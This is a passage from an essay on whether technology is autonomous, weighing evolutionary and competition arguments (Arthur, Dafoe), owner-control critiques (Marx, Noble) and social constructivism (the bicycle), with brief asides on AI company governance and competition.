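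Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt who responded to Winner's Bernal Prize lecture, emphasises how modest the method is. In a 2020 interview that Nordmann quotes, Winner says he asked his students to give up one technology they depended on for just a week and write down what happened. This can reveal habits, but a student who gives up her phone while her friends keep theirs learns mainly what it is like to be the only person without one. Nordmann sees the Covid-19 pandemic as a large, real-life version of the experiment. It was more informative in one respect, because so many people stopped travelling at once, and many firms learned that much of their work did not need an office.

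The boldest form of the remedy is to stop repairing systems as they break down. That might be a good way to learn about a little-used motorway, but it is a terrible way to learn about a water supply. In 2022 the main treatment plant in Jackson, Mississippi, failed after years of neglect, and about 150,000 people lost safe running water, which they already knew they depended on.

*The Democratic Shaping of Technology* (Winner, 2021), the published version of the lecture, describes a gentler way of examining technologies. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on the likely effects of new technologies. Winner attended some of its meetings, where scholars sat at the inner tables and people from business and other interested organisations sat around them. As he remembers it, the people in the outer seats generally felt that Congress should not limit plans for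 making money. The office published hundreds of reports but never opened its work to ordinary citizens, as he had hoped it would. After the Republicans won the 1994 elections, the new Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, ended its funding.

In the lecture Winner blames business interests and the free-market politics of the Reagan years. He suggests that similar offices survived in Europe because countries with stronger social democratic traditions left more room for public involvement. This explanation assumes that it matters who governs, which fits poorly with his earlier view that anyone in power would have to take much the same steps. He proposed that the Democrats revive the office and add a citizens' council, perhaps chosen by lot, in each of the 435 congressional districts. In July 2021, when the Democrats held the presidency and narrow majorities in Congress, Winner wrote that his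 hopes seemed more remote than ever.

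## The argument from evolution and competition

Winner's students could give up a technology for a week because nobody was waiting to take advantage of them, but a country that gave up a powerful technology for a generation would have to worry about neighbours that kept it. This leads to a version of the autonomy thesis in which competition between groups drives technology, without any mysterious force and without anyone having to want the overall result. Technologies vary, and groups with more powerful technology grow faster than the others or conquer them, unless the others copy it first.

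### Butler's machines

*Darwin Among the Machines* contains part of the idea. The English writer Samuel Butler sent it as a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. For example, the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century had given rise to the watch, and might one day die out as the great lizards had. He expected machines to become the superior race and to treat people about as kindly as people treat their horses and dogs. He wanted every machine destroyed at once, and wrote that if this was impossible, people were already slaves.

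Butler was half joking, but the last step is a real argument. People in 1863 were strong enough to smash every steam engine in the world, but Britain would have been foolish to start, because France would have kept its steam warships. What Butler called servitude to machines may therefore have been fear of other people, though his letter does not mention rivalry between nations.

### Technologies made from other technologies

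The economist W. Brian Arthur thinks that later writers who wanted a theory of evolution for machines followed Darwin too closely. He argues in *Where Darwin doesn't fit* that variation and selection explain how helicopters improve once they exist, but that no series of small changes to a piston engine produces a jet engine. Engineers make new kinds of technology by combining existing ones. The Global Positioning System, for example, combines satellites, atomic clocks, radio and computer chips to work out a position from signals' travel times. Sometimes engineers exploit a newly discovered effect, as radar exploits the reflection of radio waves from metal, but they need existing equipment to do that too. American patents fit this account, since inventors have kept finding new combinations at a steady rate while wholly new components have become much rarer.

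Arthur concludes that technology creates itself out of itself, though only with people's help, as a coral reef grows with the help of small organisms. His account is close to Ellul's idea of self-augmentation but has a clearer mechanism.

Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested the mechanism in a simulation, which they published in a journal in 2006 after an earlier version, *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak 2004). Its technologies are logic circuits, which turn true or false inputs into true or false outputs. The program had a list of needs, such as comparing or adding two numbers, and usually began with a single component, the NAND gate, whose output is false only when both its inputs are true. At each step it wired together two to twelve existing circuits at random and tested the result. If the new circuit came closer to meeting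 a need than any earlier one, or did the same job with fewer components, the program kept it as a component for later circuits.

After about 250,000 steps, or twenty hours of computing, the program had built circuits that could add two four-digit binary numbers. With a shorter list of needs, all of them useful for addition, it built an adder for eight-digit numbers within 64,000 steps. There are more than 10 to the power of 177,554 possible functions with that many inputs and outputs, so chance alone would not have found the right one. The program succeeded because it met simple needs first and built on the results.

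Arthur and Polak then removed one of the intermediate needs, the full adder, which adds the two binary digits in one column of a sum and the digit carried over from the column before. Without it, the program failed to find a circuit for adding even two-digit numbers in a million steps, because it no longer kept the partial successes that would have led to one.

Arthur also reports in *An Experiment in Evolution* that the same simple circuits appeared in a different order in different runs. Later circuits used whatever had come first, and some complex needs went unmet, though not always the same ones. Long quiet periods ended when a key component appeared and several others quickly followed.

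The simulation partly supports the development claim, because complex circuits depended on simpler ones. But it also shows that existing technology does not determine what comes next, since Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs and deleting one item changed the outcome. In the real world, customers, armies and research councils decide which needs technology should meet, and they can also drop some of those needs.

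One reply is that technologies create new needs, as cars created a need for petrol stations. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) describes a model in which needs and technologies change together. Growth without an obvious limit occurred only under strong selection on both, and random variation helped only if selection was strong enough to preserve what worked. So even when needs can grow along with technology, continued growth still depends on failures being weeded out.

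Human inventors also search with a purpose. Arthur (2016) gives the example of Gary Starkweather, who in 1972 was trying to print images from a computer and decided to paint them with a laser on the drum of a Xerox copier. The beam had to move very fast, so he used a mirror with many facets, and then he had to find an optical way to correct for misaligned facets. Each solution created the next problem, as Ellul would expect, but Starkweather had picked the original problem and could have dropped it.

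### Does technology as a whole want anything?

Kevin Kelly, who helped to launch the magazine *Wired*, makes a much stronger claim in *What Technology Wants* (2010), a talk about his book of the same name. He says that all technologies together form a kind of super-organism, which he calls the technium. A mobile phone, for example, needs perhaps a thousand other technologies to exist, and they all depend on one another. Kelly thinks that the technium has a slight but growing autonomy and wants certain things. He means that it leans towards them, as a plant leans towards light, not that it is conscious. He infers these wants from long trends that he also sees in living things, including growing complexity, diversity and specialisation.

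The historian David Nye, reviewing the book for American Scientist (2011), finds the list of wants arbitrary. He asks whether more structure brings more freedom, and says one could just as plausibly claim that technology wants to eliminate human beings. He also thinks the technium includes so much that the word defines nothing.

The comparison with a plant has another problem. Plants lean towards light because, over millions of years, those that did so left more offspring. There is only one technium, with no rivals and no offspring, so natural selection cannot have given it any leanings. Individual technologies do compete, but that explains why particular ones spread, not why the whole would have a goal. A trend towards complexity doesn't show that the technium wants complexity either. If tools began as simple as a sharpened stone, they could hardly become simpler, so the most complicated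 tool in use would tend to get more complicated over time even if nobody valued complexity.

### Dafoe: competition does the selecting

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a more careful theory in a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*. He noted that scholars mostly use "determinism" to label claims they want to dismiss, and that part of the dispute arises because people mean different things by "technology". A claim that sounds implausible about muskets alone may be reasonable about muskets together with an army's drill, pay and supply lines.

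Dafoe treats determinism as a family of claims that give more weight to technology's autonomy and to its power to shape society. These claims can differ on both. In his remark about the handmill and the steam mill, Marx attributes great power to technology but no autonomy. Arthur gives technology a good deal of autonomy but says little about how it shapes society. Ellul attributes a high degree of both to technology.

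Dafoe's general theory, "sociotechnical selectionism", is that people try out many arrangements of tools and institutions, and some last and spread while others disappear. If which ones last depends on customers' tastes or religious customs, the result will vary from place to place, as historians who stress social choice would expect. Selection through war and trade instead pushes societies everywhere towards the same arrangements. Dafoe calls this second case "military–economic adaptationism" and uses it to explain how technology can follow a path that nobody chose.

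In 1906, for example, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster and carried far more heavy guns than any battleship afloat. It made every existing battle fleet out of date, including Britain's own large one. Within a few years Germany, the United States and Japan, among others, were building similar ships. Their governments differed in constitution and religion, and any of them could have declined to build them, but a navy without such ships could not expect to win a battle against one that had them.

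The most important condition in Dafoe's account is scale. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI might weaken people's hold over their own institutions, summarises his view as saying that competition constrains the large-scale outcome even if everyone is free, locally and for a time, to make uncompetitive choices. A weaver in 1800 could keep her hand loom because she liked the work or the cloth, since she had customers who knew her and could put up with earning less each year. Her choice was real and made a difference to her life. But her children might not be able to live on what the loom brought in, and workshops that bought power looms could cut their prices and take on more weavers. A century later nearly all cloth came from power looms, even though no weaver had ever lacked a choice. Historians who see free choice in one workshop can therefore be right, as can those who see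 competition deciding the outcome over a century. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, has applied a similar argument to the automation of work.

Besides scale, Dafoe's mechanism needs a technique that gives a real advantage over rivals, and competitors able to use that advantage to take land, customers or workers. Even then, competition may not select the best technique. Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, imagines the first cars, with steering wheels in the middle, arriving on a Hawaiian island that has no traffic laws. After some crashes everyone would drive on the same side, but chance would decide which. He thinks the QWERTY keyboard and many high-technology markets became fixed in this way, because each new user made the leading product more attractive to the next. Competition can also lead firms to adopt different technologies. In the two-firm game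 in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), fiercer competition makes this more profitable, because firms that make the same choice have to share a market. An army can seldom escape its enemy by specialising in something else, so Dafoe's mechanism should work better for weapons than for consumer goods.

Competition may also favor things that are bad for the people who live with them. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." They add that an apparently beneficial invention can lower well-being if it helps unequal states outcompete more equal ones. Grain farming may be an example. Many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the hunters before them, but grain fed more people per acre, and rulers could store it, tax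 it and use it to pay soldiers.

### Two societies and one technique

Suppose two societies have economies of equal size. One adopts a new technique and grows by 3 per cent a year. The other knows about the technique but rejects it, perhaps on religious grounds, and grows by 1 per cent. After t years the first economy is (1.03/1.01)^t times as large as the second. Its share of their combined output is 50.5 per cent after one year, 55 per cent after ten, 73 per cent after fifty and 88 per cent after a hundred.

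After fifty years, the economy of the society that declined the technique is 64 per cent larger than at the start, but its neighbour's has grown more than fourfold. If both spent 5 per cent of their output on their armies at the beginning and the neighbour still does, the slower society now has to spend about 13 per cent to match it. Its leaders may well adopt the technique at that point, whatever their religion teaches. Adopting it after twenty-five years would have kept their share of the two societies' combined output from falling below 38 per cent, but would not have won back what they had already lost.

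| What happens | Size of each economy after 50 years (start = 1) | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| One adopts, the other declines | 4.38 and 1.64 | 73 and 27 |
| The second adopts after 25 years | 4.38 and 2.69 | 62 and 38 |
| Both agree to decline, and do | 1.64 and 1.64 | 50 and 50 |
| A tax cuts the adopter's growth to 1.5 per cent | 2.11 and 1.64 | 56 and 44 |

If two societies agree to decline a technique, their shares stay equal, but each can gain ground by cheating while the other keeps its word. The agreement therefore has to be binding, or cheating has to be easy to spot. If one society cheats and the other finds out after five years and adopts the technique, the honest society's share has fallen only to about 48 per cent. Quick inspection therefore makes it much less risky to trust a rival. AI developers who say that they can't slow down alone describe the same problem.

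The dreadnought race shows what such an agreement can do. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their battleships and stopped most new construction for ten years. It helped that battleships are hard to hide. The navies then competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited less strictly, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Still, the governments had halted the contest for more than a decade, though each had felt unable to leave it on its own.

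A tax, by contrast, reduces the adopter's advantage. In the table it leaves the adopter only slightly ahead, and a tax that removed the full two points would leave the societies equal. But the adopter has no reason to tax itself for its rival's benefit, so the tax would have to come from someone else, such as a federal government over both societies or trading partners who put a tariff on goods made with the technique.

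When rivalry is weak, the same gap in growth matters less. Canada's economy is less than a tenth the size of the United States economy, and Canadians do not try to match American military spending, because they have not seriously expected an invasion for most of the past century. A society with such a neighbour can decline a technique and be only somewhat poorer than it might have been. The growth rates of 3 per cent and 1 per cent are also assumptions. If declining the technique left people healthier or more willing to work together, the gap might be smaller or might not exist.

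### Where did the people go?

Winner objects that theories of technological evolution assume their conclusion. Their categories, such as species, variation and selection, have no place for people who decide things, so it follows from the choice of categories that people hardly matter. This is a fair criticism of Kelly. It also applies to a remark in one of Arthur and Polak's notes that technology creates itself provided that "we bracket the human activities that create new technologies." With that proviso, the same could be said of anything people build, including cathedrals.

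The objection is less damaging to Dafoe's argument, which begins with governments and firms that make choices and explains how rivalry can make those choices converge. But Winner's point applies to the next step. Anyone who models rivals as able only to adopt or decline will find that they have to adopt. The result in the table changes if the two societies can also sign a treaty. As with the adoption claim in general, a fair test also has to measure the advantage before the contest rather than infer it from who survived.

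Competition can therefore put a technology beyond the control of each society acting alone without putting it beyond the control of all of them acting together. This is a good explanation of the weaker claim that remained from Ellul's argument, that people lack a working procedure for changing direction together, but it gives no reason to think they could never create one.

### When selection favours restraint

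Evolution does not always favour whatever grows fastest. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and the original strain killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become the most common, because a rabbit that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to carry the virus to others.

The same can happen with techniques. Suppose that in the example the new technique also brings a 5 per cent chance each year of a disaster that halves the adopter's economy. After ten years, there is a 60 per cent chance that the adopter has escaped disaster and is ahead. After fifty years, there is about a 72 per cent chance that it has suffered at least two disasters and is behind the cautious society. Over the long run, selection now favours societies that decline the technique.

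This is a serious limit on Dafoe's mechanism, but it helps the cautious society only if that society survives until the disasters come. An aggressive neighbour that is ahead for the first ten years may use them to invade. The harm also has to fall mainly on those who use the technique. When it falls on everyone, restraint gives a society no advantage over its rivals. For example, a country that gives up coal still suffers the climate change caused by countries that burn it.

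## The reply that owners and governments are in charge

Many critics of the autonomy thesis think that owners, managers and governments choose and pay for the course technology takes, usually because it suits them, and that talk of autonomy hides what they did. Countries burn coal, for example, because particular people own mines, run power companies and sign permits. An argument about competition between countries leaves those people out, and the critics think the autonomy thesis does the same on a larger scale. Employers have good reason to prefer talk of impersonal forces, because a worker who has lost a job to a machine can argue with an employer but not with an impersonal force.

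Winner calls this outlook voluntarism and sums it up as the view that behind industrialisation there are always industrialists. He recalls Edgar Allan Poe's investigation of a chess-playing automaton, which had a man hidden inside. Winner remarks that if Ellul is right, Poe would probably find nobody inside today, whereas Marx was sure that someone was in control.

### Marx and Melman

Marx starts from wage labour. A weaver makes cloth that belongs to the mill owner, who sells it and spends part of the proceeds on more looms. The more she makes, the more she faces machinery that somebody else owns and that sets the pace of her work. Marx wrote of people's own products growing into a power over them, and Winner considers this the first coherent theory of autonomous technology. But Winner warns against stopping there, because Marx explains this strange power by the ordinary fact that another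 person owns what the worker makes.

In *Capital*, Marx distinguishes machinery from the use that owners make of it. A machine that doubles output per hour could halve the working day, yet mill owners often lengthened the day to get more out of an expensive machine before a better one appeared. Marx also thought one could write a history of the inventions since 1830 that gave employers weapons against strikes. His chief example was the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that Richard Roberts developed in Manchester in the 1820s after employers facing a strike asked him for one. The mule disappointed them because skilled men and their unions kept their place at the machines for decades, according to the economic historian William Lazonick.

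Marx shows more convincingly who profits from machines than who controls them. A mine owner can gain from a rise in the price of coal without having caused it, so profit alone doesn't prove control. Melman, who said that people can be captives only of other people, tried to show who controlled the American arms industry. In *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970), he argued that Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961, had built a central office that ran thousands of contractors much as a corporate headquarters runs its divisions.

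Identifying the office that made a decision does not prove that its head could have decided otherwise. McNamara set the number of Minuteman nuclear missiles at 1,000, far fewer than some Air Force generals wanted, and reportedly told colleagues that Congress would not accept a smaller number. This is still consistent with Melman's view, because the pressure on McNamara came from other people, in the Air Force and Congress.

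### Marcuse and Habermas on technical necessity

Marcuse thought that removing the owners would not be enough, because domination is part of technical reason itself. An engineer who looks for the most predictable process has already decided to treat materials and workers as things to control. An assembly line that fixes every movement of a worker's hands would still do so if a workers' council owned it. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Marcuse granted that a computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration equally well, but argued that technology shapes a whole culture once all production depends on it.

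In *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, Feenberg doubts that his former teacher Marcuse ever made his views on this consistent. At times Marcuse came close to Heidegger and Ellul, holding that technical reason cannot serve a free society until it changes fundamentally. But he never described the new kind of reason in enough detail for an engineer to use it.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied in a 1968 essay for Marcuse's seventieth birthday, *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*. He separated work, in which people look for effective means to a given end, from interaction, in which they agree on norms to live by, and he placed technology under work. Habermas borrowed Gehlen's idea that tools take over the tasks of limbs, senses and finally the brain. He concluded that technology is a project of the whole human species, and that no class could exchange it for a completely different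 kind. He thought the trouble starts when people treat questions about how to live together as questions about means.

Habermas thought modern governments had a strong motive to encourage this confusion. Defenders of nineteenth-century capitalism could say that people exchanged goods of equal value in the market and that the state only kept order. That defence failed once governments had to rescue the economy from slumps. Their public support came to depend on maintaining growth and preventing breakdowns, which look like jobs for specialists. Voters could still replace one team of managers with another, but nobody asked them what kind of life they wanted. The belief that technical progress dictates policy made this arrangement seem unavoidable, and Habermas called it an ideology because it kept such questions out of public debate.

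This is a good answer to Schelsky, and Greven later made a similar criticism of him. A health ministry can estimate how many babies it would save by closing small maternity units, but it can't settle by counting whether women in remote villages should have to travel two hours, or whether taxpayers should buy a helicopter instead.

However, calling a belief ideological only explains why people hold it, and a convenient belief can still be true. Habermas also conceded that social interests, though they still set the direction and pace of technical progress, had become almost indistinguishable from a general interest in keeping the system going. This leaves few identifiable people in charge. And because he attributed technology to the human species as a whole, he had little to say about why engineers build one machine instead of another.

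### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The historian David Noble studied such a choice in *Social choice in machine design* (1979). Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into shape, and in the 1940s skilled machinists worked them with cranks and levers. After the Second World War, American engineers found two ways to automate the job.

General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape, and playing back the tape produced identical parts. In numerical control, programmers replaced the machinist's first part by turning the engineering drawing into a mathematical description of the cutter's path, and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea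 to the US Air Force in 1949, and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a machine in 1952.

The Air Force had spent at least 62 million dollars on numerical control by 1959. Until 1953 only one toolmaker, Giddings and Lewis, invested its own money in the technology. Then the Air Force undertook to buy, install and maintain more than a hundred of the machines in its contractors' factories, and the other toolmakers joined in. The Air Force also pressed for a standard programming language that could guide a cutter along five axes. Aircraft makers could accept the language because their contracts covered their costs, but it required large computers and mathematically trained programmers, which most small workshops could not afford.

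Record-playback had no such sponsor. Giddings and Lewis bought Gisholt and shelved its record-playback system. General Electric demonstrated its own version to manufacturers, one of whom said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." An engineer who had helped to develop both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of speed and output, whereas numerical control gave that control to management. Managers at General Electric had recent reasons to care about this, since in 1946 machinists had led the biggest strike in the company's history.

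Noble concludes that managers' desire for control and engineers' distrust of human judgment helped numerical control prevail over alternatives such as record-playback. But he grants that record-playback could not make the complicated four- and five-axis parts the Air Force wanted, and that numerical control promised larger savings on templates and labour. The publisher's description of his book *Forces of Production* (1984) goes further and calls the rejected methods "equally promising". That may have been true for small workshops, but it was not true for the most difficult aircraft parts.

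Other historians disagreed about the book. According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, the labour historian David Brody accused Noble of dogmatism and of neglecting the differences between what the military and corporations wanted. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought Noble had disregarded economic explanations.

B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the trade, made a more practical objection in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that small workshops had about 90 per cent of the numerically controlled machines and kept experienced machinists in charge of them. The journalist James Fallows replied with a survey from the previous year, in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 per cent of the machines. Fallows's figure looks sounder, but it still leaves 40 per cent in smaller plants, where owners had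 fewer workers and so less need to use the machines to discipline them.

Computer-controlled machine tools did eventually save labour. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, which covers 1970 to 2010, found that industries more exposed to them raised output per worker and cut production jobs, although union members escaped the job losses. The pursuit of profit could therefore explain much of the tools' later spread. But these savings cannot show that the Air Force backed the better design in 1949, because nobody spent 62 million dollars improving the alternative, record-playback.

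Noble's evidence from the shop floor also complicates his story. Castings sprang out of shape and cutting tools wore down, so the new machines needed skilled attention, and managers who had put unskilled people on them soon changed their minds. Operators set the speed to 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed rate, and some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 per cent. Marx's writings allow for this continued need for skill. Adler's *Marx machines and skill* reports that they contain two accounts of skill, only one of which relies on machines making workers less skilled.

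At a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers did not let operators change the programs and often locked the controls. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, with the same types of machine, operators routinely rewrote the programs to suit themselves. The Norwegian union was powerful, had hired its own computer scientists, and had a shop steward whose job was to examine new systems. This comparison is in some ways better evidence than the contest between the two designs, because workers had more power at Kongsberg while the technology was much the same.

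### Boilers, child labour and cotton

Noble's case fits Feenberg's general argument that technical considerations rule out designs that do not work but usually leave several that do, and that people choose among those for other reasons. Once they settle on one, he argues, engineers write it into textbooks and standards, and later engineers see it as the natural way to build the thing.

His best-known example is the steamboat boiler. In the United States, boiler explosions killed or injured more than 5,000 people between 1816, when reformers first proposed safety rules, and 1852, when Congress passed an effective law. Engineers knew how to make safer boilers, with thicker walls and better valves. Suppose that a safer boiler cost an extra 1,000 dollars and reduced the chance of losing a 20,000-dollar boat by three percentage points. It would save the owner 600 dollars on average, less than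 its extra cost, so he would keep the dangerous one. If he also had to pay 20,000 dollars to the victims of an explosion, the safer boiler would save him 1,200 dollars on average, and he would buy it. His choice would change because of his liability, even though the technology was the same. Congress acted more directly, requiring safer boilers and sending inspectors to check them.

Feenberg's other example is child labour. British mill owners had organised their work around small, cheap workers, and when Parliament debated factory laws in the 1840s, opponents said shorter hours would ruin the industry. Parliament restricted hours anyway. The industry kept growing with better machines and more skilled adults, and children eventually went to school instead. Few people now regard their absence from factories as a loss of efficiency.

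In both examples governments overruled owners, which is evidence against the idea that owners alone decide. But this can take a long time, and owners kept their dangerous boilers for 36 years after regulation was first proposed. Neither law made anyone give up steam power or spinning machines. The range of workable designs that Feenberg points to may be wide when people choose a boiler but much narrower when they decide whether to industrialise.

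In *The Power of the Machine* (2001) and later work, the Swedish anthropologist Alf Hornborg argues that an industrial machine can keep running only if its owners can trade its products for more labour, land and fuel than were used to make them. He estimates that a British manufacturer in 1850 who traded cotton cloth for raw cotton of the same price got about eight hours of overseas labour, much of it by enslaved people, for every hour of British labour. Hornborg calls it fetishism to credit the machine with wealth that came from those terms of trade. On this view, technology seems autonomous only to people who ignore the distant labour and resources it depends on.

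The American Civil War supports Hornborg's argument. After 1861, the war cut off most of the cotton supply, and many Lancashire mills stood idle although their engines still worked. But unequal exchange does not explain everything a machine does. Indian hand spinners needed about 50,000 hours to spin a hundred pounds of cotton, while an operative with Roberts's mule needed about 135. Both started with raw cotton, so the labour of growing it cannot account for the difference. Hornborg explains who could afford the mills and who got rich from them better than he explains why they spun so much faster.

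### Seven founders and a trust

The AI company Anthropic has put in writing who controls it. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the terms. A holding company that belongs to seven co-founders has a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9 per cent, however many shares they own. The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Another single share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, elect a majority of the board.

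Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* names the seven as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of them can decide how to vote their share. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it can replace the directors it elected.

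Anyone can look up who controls Anthropic, so Ellul's complaint that nobody specifies which humans are to master technique does not apply to it. If the company trains a dangerous model, its founders cannot claim that nobody had the authority to stop it. In the filing, the company also warns investors that its public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, so its structure at least permits restraint.

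Formal authority can fail when a company depends on other people's money and work. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, whose directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME reports that Altman returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity. Two of the directors who had fired him resigned. Anthropic's founders cannot lose a shareholder vote, but their staff could leave and their suppliers could refuse credit.

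### From technology to capital

Altman's return suggests a counter-reply that Marx supplied. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg notes that Marxists often denounce the personal power of capitalists, whereas Marx saw the capitalist as a mere agent of anonymous structures, under pressure from both the market and resisting workers. Owners may choose the machines, but competition limits their choices.

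Marx's *Capital* describes capitalist production with the formula M – C – M′. Someone with money (M) buys commodities (C), such as cotton, machines and labour, and uses them to produce something that sells for more money (M′). Suppose a mill owner turns 100 pounds into 110 and spends the extra ten on his house. He starts the next round with 100 pounds, but a rival who reinvested the profit starts with 110 and can soon buy better machines. The first owner will fall behind, whatever his reasons for spending the money. Marx therefore wrote of capital as a self-moving subject that continues to expand while individual capitalists come and go. If he was right, the owners who control technology are themselves driven by a process that nobody directs, and it is capital rather than technology that is autonomous.

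If technology followed its own course, companies would keep developing whatever worked, but if capital determines the course, they will drop what works but is unprofitable. Antibiotics are evidence for the second theory. Doctors hold new ones in reserve so that bacteria do not become resistant to them, which keeps sales low, and most large drug companies have stopped trying to develop them. The American firm Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt the following year.

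Capital cannot explain the whole course of technology either, since Soviet planners also pursued it hard. Some Marxists also grant technology some independence from ownership. In *The forces of production, lean production and management*, Vidal draws on a study of 31 American manufacturing firms to argue that the forces of production, which include machines and skills, are relatively autonomous from the relations of ownership.

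Noble's case is also evidence against the idea that owners only obey the market. Aircraft makers adopted numerical control when military contracts meant they didn't have to keep costs down, and Noble thinks their managers valued control over production for more than the profit it might bring. They could act on that preference because the Air Force was paying. Owners seem to have the most freedom when they are protected from their rivals. Anthropic's founders are protected from their own shareholders, but they still have to compete with OpenAI and Google. NDTV Profit puts the company's cloud liabilities at 750 billion dollars, and it will have to sell a great deal of AI to pay them.

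However, governments can change what is profitable. In 2022 the health service in England began paying a fixed yearly fee for each of two new antibiotics, regardless of how many patients needed them, so that companies could make money from drugs that doctors were trying not to use.

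## The reply that societies shape their technologies

In the 1980s a group of sociologists began to explain the form of technologies by the different things people want from them. A drug company, a health service and a patient, for example, want different things from a new antibiotic. This approach, social constructivism, attributes influence to many more people than Marx or Melman did, including users, advertisers and even people who hate the technology. Pinch and Bijker (1984) developed the method through a study of the bicycle in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*.

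### One bicycle, several problems

In the 1870s the usual bicycle was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. The pedals drove the front wheel directly, so one turn of the pedals turned the wheel once. A 56-inch wheel carried the rider about 4.5 metres per turn, and a 36-inch wheel only 2.9 metres. Riders who wanted speed therefore chose the largest wheel their legs could manage, and sat so high and so far forward that a stone in the road could throw them over the handlebars.

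Pinch and Bijker start by looking for "relevant social groups", whose members all attach the same meaning to a machine. In their view, a feature of the machine is a problem only if some group considers it one. Most riders of the high-wheeler were "young men of means and nerve" who rode for sport and found the danger part of the appeal. Women were expected to keep to tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Some villagers threw stones at cyclists or pushed sticks into their wheels. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* treats the high-wheeler as two machines, a "Macho machine" to some groups and an "Unsafe machine" to others.

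Some designers responded by modifying the high-wheeler, as in the Xtraordinary of 1878 and the Facile of 1879. Lawson's Bicyclette, also of 1879, had a lower front wheel and a chain that drove the back one. A chain removes the conflict between speed and safety. If the sprocket at the pedals has twice as many teeth as the one on the wheel, a 28-inch wheel goes as far per turn of the pedals as a 56-inch wheel driven directly by the pedals. Yet the Bicyclette failed commercially, while manufacturers sold some of the modified high-wheelers. Pinch and Bijker think that historians who describe a direct progression from the high-wheeler through Lawson's design to the modern bicycle are relying on their knowledge of which design eventually succeeded.

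The competition ended in what Pinch and Bijker call closure, when the groups agreed that their problems were solved. They could agree on this even if no one had solved the original problem. The makers of the Facile advertised it as almost absolutely safe, although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. John Dunlop's air tyre was meant to reduce vibration, but sporting cyclists did not mind vibration, most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, and the public laughed at it. It succeeded because riders who used it began to win races, and soon no serious racer used anything else. By 1898 everyone took it for granted that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a diamond frame, a rear chain drive and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker therefore treat its invention as a process that took nineteen years.

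This is good evidence against a strong form of the development claim. The technology of 1880 allowed several kinds of bicycle, as Feenberg would expect, and the groups' preferences influenced which kind engineers improved. But the available parts mattered too. Lawson may have failed partly because his 1879 machine came too early. Hans Renold patented a much better chain the next year, and John Kemp Starley's Rover, the first low, chain-driven bicycle to sell well, appeared in 1885.

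Constructivists go further and refuse to explain a machine's success by the fact that it works. Aibar (1996) argues in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* that working is an outcome of the process and so cannot be its cause. The air tyre is hard to reconcile with this rule, because cyclists chose speed as the test but not which tyre would pass it. The people who had laughed at the tyre stopped when they saw the results.

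A later case shows how much the choice of test matters. In 1933 Francis Faure, a second-rank French cyclist, rode a recumbent, which is pedalled lying back, and broke a record for the distance ridden in an hour that had stood since 1914. The next year cycling's international governing body adopted a definition of the racing bicycle that excluded recumbents. Ahmed and colleagues (2014), who apply Pinch and Bijker's method to the case, describe the governing body as a "super actor" that helped to settle the question for everyone else. Recumbents are awkward in traffic and on steep hills, so they might never have become common anyway. But they lost the chance to win people over on the race track, which the air tyre had been able to do.

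### Techniques that neighbours do not copy

Anthropologists found that people also disagree about techniques much older than the bicycle. Pierre Lemonnier studied the Anga, about a dozen related groups in the mountains of Papua New Guinea, and mapped features of their arrows, bark capes, traps, houses and fences. These features often varied in ways that did not match differences in climate, plants or animals. Anga groups traded and fought with their neighbours, so they knew other ways of doing things, but many kept to their own.

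Lemonnier's explanation is that techniques also serve social purposes. The Baruya, one of the Anga groups, build garden fences much stronger than is needed to keep out pigs. Men build them with their brothers-in-law and with others who were initiated at the same time, and Lemonnier thinks a sturdy fence shows how well these men cooperate. A man who copied a neighbour's lighter fence would save work, but he would lose an occasion to build with these men.

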